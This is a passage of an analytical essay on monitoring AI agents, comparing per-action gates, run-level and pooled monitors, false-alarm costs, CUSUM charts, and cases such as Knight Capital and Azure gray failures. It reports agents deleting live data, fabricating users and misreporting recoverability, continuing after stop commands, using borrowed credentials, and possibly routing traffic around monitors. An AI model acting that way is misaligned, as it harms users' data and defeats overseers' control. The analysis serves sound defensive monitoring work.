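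Perrow argues that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have serious accidents sooner or later, whatever precautions its operators take, and he calls these accidents "normal" for that reason. As Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the parts of an interactively complex system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects many others, so operators have little time to work out what is happening.

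DynamoDB fits the description well, since nobody had planned for the clash between its Enactors, and other services began failing within three minutes.

Perrow also argues that safety measures can make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. AWS's three Enactors are a similar case, because the extra copies that protected DynamoDB's updates also made the race condition possible.

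Automated protections can also spread a failure. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents in which connections between automated systems passed on failures that would otherwise have stayed isolated. Some connections let a single fault disable both a system and its backup. The study has the same limitation as the five cases above, because it can show how failures spread but not how often similar connections cause no trouble.

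### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers pointed out that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied organisations such as US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the features these researchers considered important, including technical expertise, stable procedures, close attention to problems and a willingness to learn. Front-line workers also need the freedom to depart from a foolish rule in a crisis. Scott Sagan notes, in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), that the argument does not require people to be perfectly rational.

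Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a controller's mistake before two planes meet. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. If so, the good safety records don't refute Perrow, because these systems lack tight coupling, one of the properties he considers dangerous.

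But Perrow's own classification of industries has problems too. He rates nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet none had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He puts manufacturing in the safest group, although oil refineries and chemical plants often have accidents. He admits that he may have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they had accidents. If he did, the theory would appear to predict accident rates that he had used to build it.

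Sagan collected many near misses involving nuclear weapons, but Leveson and colleagues note that a reader could take them as proof of either luck or good defences.

The two properties are useful for finding weak points in a system, even if they are poor at ranking whole industries. Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable is harder to accept, because engineers can often reduce the coupling. Railway's 48-hour delay before permanently deleting data leaves time to correct a mistake, roughly as the space between aircraft does. Dulac and colleagues add that people can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship could sink. Loose coupling usually has drawbacks, though. Planes that fly further apart carry fewer passengers per hour, and deleted volumes kept for two days take up storage.

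The high-reliability researchers' advice may be harder for companies that run agents to follow. The researchers write that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical" about their work. AWS's engineers are experts in their own systems, but they had no established procedure when EC2's management program stopped making progress. A company that lets an agent make changes faster than its staff can review them will probably know even less about the current state of its systems.

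### Watts's model of cascades

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) offers a mathematical explanation for why a system can absorb hundreds of small failures and then collapse after one that looks just like the others. Perrow's theory doesn't explain this.

Watts's model is a network of points, called nodes, with random links between them. Each node is off or on. Watts mostly describes the nodes as people who copy their neighbours, but "on" can also stand for a failed service. A node switches on when the share of its neighbours that are on reaches a threshold, φ, and then stays on. Watts switches on a single node and follows what happens.

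One of the thresholds Watts uses is 0.18, or 18%. At that threshold, a node with five neighbours fails when one of them does, because one in five is 20%. A node with six neighbours fails only after two of them do, because one in six is about 17%. Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if one failed neighbour is enough to make it fail.

A small failure can spread across a very large network only if the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that covers a substantial part of it. In a random network, this happens when

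Σ k(k − 1)·ρₖ·pₖ > z

Here k is a number of neighbours, pₖ is the share of nodes that have k neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a node is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every value of k. Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of new links a failure can travel along each time it crosses one link. If this number is above one, the failure can multiply, and if it is below one, the failure usually dies out.

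Adding links to a network gives a failure more paths to spread along, but also makes each node less sensitive to any single neighbour. In a sparse network, most failures stop because they run out of links, and cascades of all sizes occur. The best-connected nodes there are much more likely than average ones to start a large cascade. In a dense network, nearly every failure stops immediately because the neighbouring nodes are stable, but a rare failure gets past them and spreads through almost the whole network.

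Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with about six neighbours each. In one trial, failures cascaded through the entire network. In the others, they died out early. An observer who had watched only those other trials would have thought the system very safe. The shock that caused the collapse was, in Watts's words, "a priori indistinguishable" from the other shocks.

In this model, an observer who looks only at the shocks can't tell which will spread, but someone who knew every link and threshold in the network could. They wouldn't need to know the order in which nodes fail, because failed nodes never recover and the same ones will have failed by the end in any order.

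The model is also only a rough guide to software. Watts acknowledges that random networks are not very realistic. More importantly, his nodes become more stable as they gain neighbours, whereas a service that needs five others may fail if any one of them does. EC2's management program could not renew its leases without DynamoDB, however many other services were still running. Each extra dependency of this kind makes a service more fragile, so a dense network of software could be more dangerous than the model implies.

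Even within the model, the boundary between safe and unsafe networks is approximate. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports large cascades in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes where the theory predicted none. The theory assumes an infinite network, but real networks are finite.

### What the action alone can reveal

Suppose agents remove the same entry from 1,000 different networks. One removal takes down a payment service at a cost of $1 million, and the other 999 have no effect. The average loss is $1,000 per removal, and a program that reads only the command can't do better than estimate $1,000 for each, although no single removal costs close to that. Training a better model on the text of commands wouldn't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the expensive removal from the others.

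Only information from elsewhere can improve the estimate. The state of the target often helps most, as it would have with DynamoDB's DNS record. A list of the services that depended on DynamoDB would have shown roughly how many would fail.

Neither would have shown how long the outage would last, because that depended on later failures in EC2 and the load balancers, some of which AWS's engineers discovered only as they happened. It was therefore much easier to predict that the deletion would do serious harm than that the harm would continue for almost twelve hours after the repair.

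At Meta, the outcome depended on whether an employee would follow the agent's advice without checking it, which even a complete map of the software would not have shown.

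## Whether to watch single actions or the whole system

A monitor can examine a call and its target more closely, or examine the calls around it, to look for what the command's text leaves out. Both take computing power and people's time, and specialists disagree about where to use those resources.

### Matching the check to the action

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends automated systems that follow an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or call in a person. The need for such monitoring grows with the stakes of the agent's actions, how hard they are to undo, and what the agent's design allows it to do (its "affordances"). An agent that can alter critical code needs closer monitoring than one that schedules meetings. Similarly,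 an agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

The argument for watching single actions is that an agent's actions cause the harm, and a check before an action runs can still prevent it. Even an accurate report on the PocketOS deletion, written afterward, could not have kept the database online that Saturday.

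Rating an agent beforehand is harder than it sounds, though. Partnership on AI lists work in a test environment as reversible, and the PocketOS agent was working in one, so a firm that rated the agent by its task would have monitored it lightly. To rate it correctly, the firm would have needed to know what the agent could reach with any credential on the machine, and Crane did not know that.

Low-stakes actions can also cause serious harm together. The report classes writing bios and building websites as low-stakes, which is sensible for a freelancer's website. But if a fraudster's agent wrote 50,000 fake bios, each one would still count as low-stakes. Partnership on AI asks for checks across the steps of an agent's workflow as well as before each action. These checks could still miss a scheme spread over a hundred accounts, because each account has a separate workflow.

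### Approvals that add up to something nobody approved

Kida Huang argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) that checks on single operations are at the wrong level to catch harm. Users describe a task in ordinary language, the software enforces rules about individual operations, and the consequences appear in the outcome. A record might show that a user gave "forty-seven green lights" without showing what the 47 approved steps led to. Huang criticises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for requiring human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying at which level it should happen. Singapore's framework for agents includes continuous monitoring, but he thinks it still depends too much on identifying risky actions in advance.

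Huang's examples don't support the argument very well. In one, an entrepreneur spent days building software with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, invented 4,000 fake users, and wrongly told him the data was unrecoverable. Huang attributes this to many unchallenged operations in a row. But a gate could have held the deletion of live records regardless of what happened in the previous eight days.

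In another example, a researcher at Meta asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before doing either. It began deleting messages in bulk and continued after she sent stop commands from her phone. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her instruction. A gate that stored the instruction outside that memory would have blocked the first deletion.

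The click farm is a better example for him, because there is no single click that anyone should have stopped. The first message on the OpenAI agents' board is also a better example, because it was only a request for a file.

Huang wants users to approve the desired end state before an agent starts work. He cites a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should delegate a task unless software can verify the result. That could work for "convert these 400 files and keep the originals", where a program can count the files afterwards. It is much harder for "tidy up the test environment", because an engineer who could list exactly what to delete would have little left to delegate. A check that comes only at the end is also too late to prevent irreversible actions. Huang accepts that most open-ended use of agents does not meet the verification condition. He regards such use as granting a licence, which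 leaves open who is responsible for the result.

Researchers who build monitors have found similar gaps. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that most existing guard models either judge each decision separately, and so struggle to detect individually harmless steps that together cause harm, or give a verdict only after the run has ended. *StepSafe* (2026) attributes the problem partly to training data, whose labels mark a run or a step as unsafe but don't show where the risk first became visible or the last step at which stopping the agent would have helped. For example, a monitor trained only to recognise the PocketOS agent's deletion request would not have responded when the agent took the token.

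A gate that checks actions one at a time can catch more multi-step violations if it keeps a record of earlier actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a gate that records what earlier actions have done and checks whether the next one would complete a forbidden combination. Out of 80 violations that built up over several steps, the gate caught 86% with the full record, 60% when the record lacked only the links that trace where data came from, and 20% with no record.

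The memory had little effect on ordinary work. The gate raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases. Two agents each attempted 120 harmless tasks, and the number completed fell from 104 to 100 for one and from 110 to 106 for the other.

Those agents were small models limited to 15 actions, and the researchers had designed the forbidden combinations themselves. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents took thousands of actions in a pattern that nobody had written down. The gate also needs good records. When it received only part of them and blocked whatever it couldn't judge, the agents completed just 76.7% of the harmless tasks. Asking for approval didn't solve the problem either. For violations that depended on a link between several steps, each of the two approval screens the researchers compared led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

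### What false alarms cost

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) explain in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* why a company would find it difficult to check everything, even if both kinds of check are useful. In cybersecurity, analysts already receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. The essay reports burnout among 71% of staff in security operations centres. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend that companies concentrate their monitoring on high-stakes deployments. Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI and is an author of its report.

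Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful. A checker catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If it checks every call, it raises 90 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones (0.5% of 999,900). Only about one alert in 57 is real, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 50 in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

Now suppose that 8,000 of the calls are irreversible, the same 0.8% as in Anthropic's sample, and that they include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If the checker examines only those 8,000, it raises 72 true alerts and about 40 false ones (0.5% of 7,920), so nearly two thirds of the alerts are real. But it fails to catch 28 harmful calls, including 20 that it never examines.

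At five minutes per alert, reviewers would need about 424 hours if the checker examined every call and a little over nine hours if it examined only the irreversible ones. They would spend the additional 415 hours to catch 18 more harmful calls, or about 23 hours for each. That is worthwhile if each call would expose a hospital's patient records, but not if each would misplace a file that the user can restore in a minute.

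A company can also check everything and then check the flagged calls again, as Anthropic does with the two-stage classifier in Claude Code. Suppose a slower second check clears 95% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 10% of the true alerts:

| What the checker examines | Harmful calls caught | False alarms | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 90 | About 5,000 | 10 |
| Only the 8,000 irreversible calls | 72 | About 40 | 28 |
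| Every call, with a second check on flagged ones | 81 | About 250 | 19 |

With these figures, the second check catches more harm than looking only at irreversible calls, and reviewers still have a manageable number of alerts. The second check need not use much computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged.

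The comparison depends heavily on how many of the harmful calls are irreversible. If only 20 of the 100 were, checking irreversible calls alone would catch 18 and miss 82. That could easily happen at a company whose main danger is leaks, because reading a private file changes nothing and so wouldn't count as irreversible. Nobody has measured this share, and Anthropic's 0.8% figure is not a substitute for it. A company could estimate its own share by checking a random sample of all its calls for a few weeks before deciding which ones to ignore.

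False alarms also accumulate over a run. If a checker judges each call separately, wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and makes its errors independently, a harmless run of 100 calls has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995^100). For a run of 500 calls, the chance is 92%. A rule that stopped the whole run at the first alert would stop most long runs even when they were harmless.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a large effect of this kind when language models checked written reasoning step by step and flagged the whole text if they objected to any step. DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared only 17.8% of the texts it should have cleared, while Claude Fable 5 cleared 96.7%. The number of checks wasn't the only reason for the false alarms, because the monitors also couldn't see what came later in the text. A live monitor can't see later steps either.

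All these calculations assume that each call is either harmful or harmless by itself. When a click farm makes a million clicks, no single click is harmful, so even a checker that makes no errors would raise no alerts.

### Two control charts

Factories face a similar choice when they monitor production for faults. A control chart plots repeated measurements of a process and signals when the process seems to have changed. A Shewhart chart treats each reading separately and raises an alarm if one is more than three standard deviations (σ, a measure of how much readings usually vary) from the normal average. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations that would not set off an alarm individually.

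The rule for increases is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

Here yᵢ is how far the latest reading is above the normal average, measured in standard deviations, and Cᵢ is the running total. The chart subtracts an allowance, k, at every reading so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and the total can't fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, h. A second total tracks decreases in the same way. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, users typically set k to 0.5, and a common choice for h is 5.

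*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses simulated data with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. These could represent the gigabytes a firm's agents upload each hour. After the seventh hour, the average rises to about 56.5, perhaps because an agent has started copying files to an outside address. The next five readings are 59.8, 59.5, 59.3, 55.7 and 57.2. None is above 65, so the Shewhart chart gives no alarm. The CUSUM total rises from 0.1 to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and then 5.9, which sets off the alarm at the fifth reading.

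The chapter also gives the average number of readings before each chart raises an alarm:

| Shift in the average | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster for large shifts, because one extreme reading is enough to trigger it. In a similar table from the statistics software company JMP, CUSUM is still slightly faster at 2.5σ (3.1 readings against 3.2), so the Shewhart chart becomes faster somewhere between 2.5σ and 3σ. According to the textbook, people often run both charts at once. They get false alarms from both, but they catch both sudden jumps and slow drifts fairly quickly.

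A monitoring team could apply the same pair of rules to counts of deletions, outgoing data or failed logins. The published delays would be only a rough guide, since they assume readings that vary randomly around a stable average. Agents work in bursts, so a company's busiest release day might look like an attack. False alarms also increase with the number of charts. A hosting company that kept an hourly Shewhart chart for each of 1,000 customers could expect nearly three false alarms every hour. Neither chart would have prevented PocketOS's loss, because the call that deleted the volume would have been counted only after the volume was gone.

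One refinement would suit agents particularly well. After workers stop a process to repair it, they can restart the CUSUM total at half the limit instead of at zero, so that the alarm sounds sooner if the repair failed. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this cuts the average delay in detecting a 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7 after repairing the service its agents had broken into, and the agents were back on the internet by the next day. Stricter monitoring in the first days after the repair would have been well worth a few extra false alarms.

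### Knight Capital's missing limits

Stockbrokers have to limit both single orders and their total exposure. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in an accident that shows why. The accident involved ordinary automation, not an AI agent. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

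Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function.

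When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares per trade. A limit on the size of a single order would have let trades that small through. Knight had a limit on prices, but it didn't apply because the customer orders had arrived before the market opened.

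A limit on the total would have worked much better. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

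A broker needs a limit on single orders as well as on the total. Suppose the total limit is $1 billion, and a clerk who means to buy $50,000 of shares types $50 million. The order is well within the total, so only a limit on single orders will stop it. Conversely, a million orders of $5,000 each would pass any reasonable limit on single orders but add up to $5 billion. The US rule on market access requires brokers to block erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total. The SEC found that Knight had failed to meet either requirement.

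The check best suited to this fault was a comparison between what entered the router and what left it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, something is wrong by the 1,001st, even though that trade looks like all the others. A similar check for the tidying agent might allow 20 deletions for the whole job and hold the 21st. This check would sit at the edge but need a running count, much like the gate that remembers earlier steps. The count wouldn't show whether a particular deletion was a mistake, so test-data-2 could still be among the first 20.

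Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would not have required finding the fault, and the SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

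Knight could have reviewed its systems more widely after an earlier accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its others could also send erroneous orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 accident, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

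### When the central monitor sees nothing wrong

Knight's staff could at least see that something was wrong. In other cases, the central monitor reports a healthy system while its users can't work. In *Gray Failure*, Peng Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) say a system has a gray failure when at least one program or person using it observes a fault but the system's own monitor observes none. They attribute most incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to gray failure.

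In one type of incident, a software fault cut virtual servers off from the network. The monitor kept receiving a regular signal that the servers were running, because the signal travelled by a local route instead of the broken connection. Nothing triggered a repair until a customer complained.

The way people use a system affects who notices a fault. Suppose a data centre has four main switches and one of them silently loses some of its traffic. If each message takes a random route, a program that sends one message per request has a 25% chance of using the faulty switch. A program that sends 20 messages per request has a 99.7% chance of using it at least once (1 − 0.75^20). The second program might be slow on almost every request, even though the neighbouring switches still treat the faulty one as healthy.

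Gray failures can also grow until they are obvious, and by then it is too late. In one Azure incident, a storage server was almost full, but because of a reporting fault, the program that allocated storage didn't receive this information and kept sending data there. The server crashed, restarted and crashed again. The system eventually removed it, which put more pressure on the other servers, and they began to fail in the same way.

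An agent's mistake can look like a success to a central monitoring team. When an agent deletes the wrong volume, the request succeeds, the hosting company's error count doesn't rise, and the agent reports that the task is done. If the volume held a rental company's bookings, the people who notice are customers at the counter whose bookings no longer exist. A monitoring team that reads only agents' logs will learn of the mistake late. It could find out sooner by matching customers' complaints with recent agent actions.

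Huang and colleagues found it useful to pool failure reports. A report that one server has lost contact with its disk doesn't show whether the storage, the network or the server's own software is at fault, and teams at Microsoft sometimes blamed one another. When engineers compared failures from many servers with a map of the network, they could often trace the failures to an overloaded storage system or a switch that had restarted. The researchers think it also matters where reports are pooled. A monitor close to the core of the system may miss what users experience, while one close to the users may detect a fault late because backup systems hide it at first. They suggest a separate monitoring layer outside the core system, connected to the system's own monitors.

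### Privacy, cost and coverage

Pooled monitoring raises a privacy problem because someone must collect information about many people's work. Shorter records don't solve it, since a one-line summary of a medical search can still reveal the illness. Sumers and colleagues therefore apply the same access controls to Anthropic's summaries as to the original conversations, and only the company's safeguards team uses the system. A reviewer reads the report on an account first and opens conversations only if the report suggests a violation. This limits what employees read, though a model still summarises the activity of people who have done nothing wrong.

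A gate can sometimes work with much less information. A hosting company can protect a volume knowing only that a service is using it, without seeing the engineer's conversation with the agent. That advantage shrinks as the gate keeps more of the run's history. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for agents' logs, with rules from the start about what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it.

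Storage and computing also limit monitoring. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities and credit histories, and think recording every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical. They point to network engineers, who may record only one packet in 1,000. Like OpenAI's 5% sample, such sampling suits repeated behaviour but would probably miss a single act. Sampling can therefore save money on pooled monitoring, but a gate has to check every call of the kind it guards.

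Restricting what agents can do may be cheaper than watching them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is for the others. This is true of a list of forbidden commands, but less true of a broad safeguard such as Railway's 48-hour delay, which protects a volume whether an agent, an employee or a script deletes it. A company that relied on the delay would still need to monitor for leaks.

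*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers don't generally disclose how much of their own internal agents' activity they monitor, though it cites an OpenAI figure that less than 0.1% of traffic is uncovered. Even that share could matter, since 0.1% of a million calls is 1,000 calls, and the uncovered calls may not be typical. In July, OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the hacking tests, where they were most needed. The paper suggests that outside evaluators check coverage of the most sensitive activity in particular, and test whether agents can route their own traffic around the monitors.

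When a model runs on a user's own hardware, the developer can't see what it does, but the systems it acts on can still respond, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents had broken in. A bank's cap on transfers works the same way whether the request comes from a commercial agent, a downloaded model or a person. This is a strong reason for hosts to have their own gates, even if developers' monitoring improves. But a host sees only its own share of the activity, so an agent that spreads its work over a hundred websites may never reach a limit on any of them.

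### Which check suits which harm

For a company with a small budget, Partnership on AI's approach is the better place to start. Irreversible calls are few enough to check at a gate without overwhelming anyone, and a later verdict can't undo them. Automatic caps on totals should come next, because they are cheap and work even when no one knows why the calls are happening. Huang's criticism still applies to the risks that remain, since a company could have excellent gates and never notice that its service hosts a click farm. The table shows what each kind of check can contribute.

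| Harm | Gate | Run-level monitor | Pooled monitor | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One irreversible call, such as deleting a live volume | Best chance, if it holds or delays the call | May catch an earlier sign, such as a borrowed credential | Too late for the first victim | Can persuade a host to add a delay for all customers |
| Steps in one run that look harmless but add up to theft | Can work if it remembers earlier steps | Best chance | Helps if the pattern recurs in other runs | Supplies cases for testing monitors |
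| Harm spread over many accounts or agents, such as a click farm | Passes each action, though a cap can limit the total | Sees only a fragment | Best chance | Lets companies match their records |
| Runaway repetition, as at Knight Capital | Best chance, with an automatic cap on the total | Can notice the loop and stop the run | Can find the same fault elsewhere | Leads to a repair of the underlying fault |
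| A routine change that breaks a fragile system | Helps only if it checks the state of the target | Little help | Shows the fault spreading, but perhaps not the cause | Best chance, if someone then repairs the weak point |
| Wrong advice that a person follows, as at Meta | Can require approval before the agent posts | May notice that the agent posted without permission | Little help | Shows where staff need to verify advice |
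| Harm by a model on private hardware | Works only at the affected system | Unavailable to outsiders | Works only if affected hosts share data | May be the only way other hosts find out |
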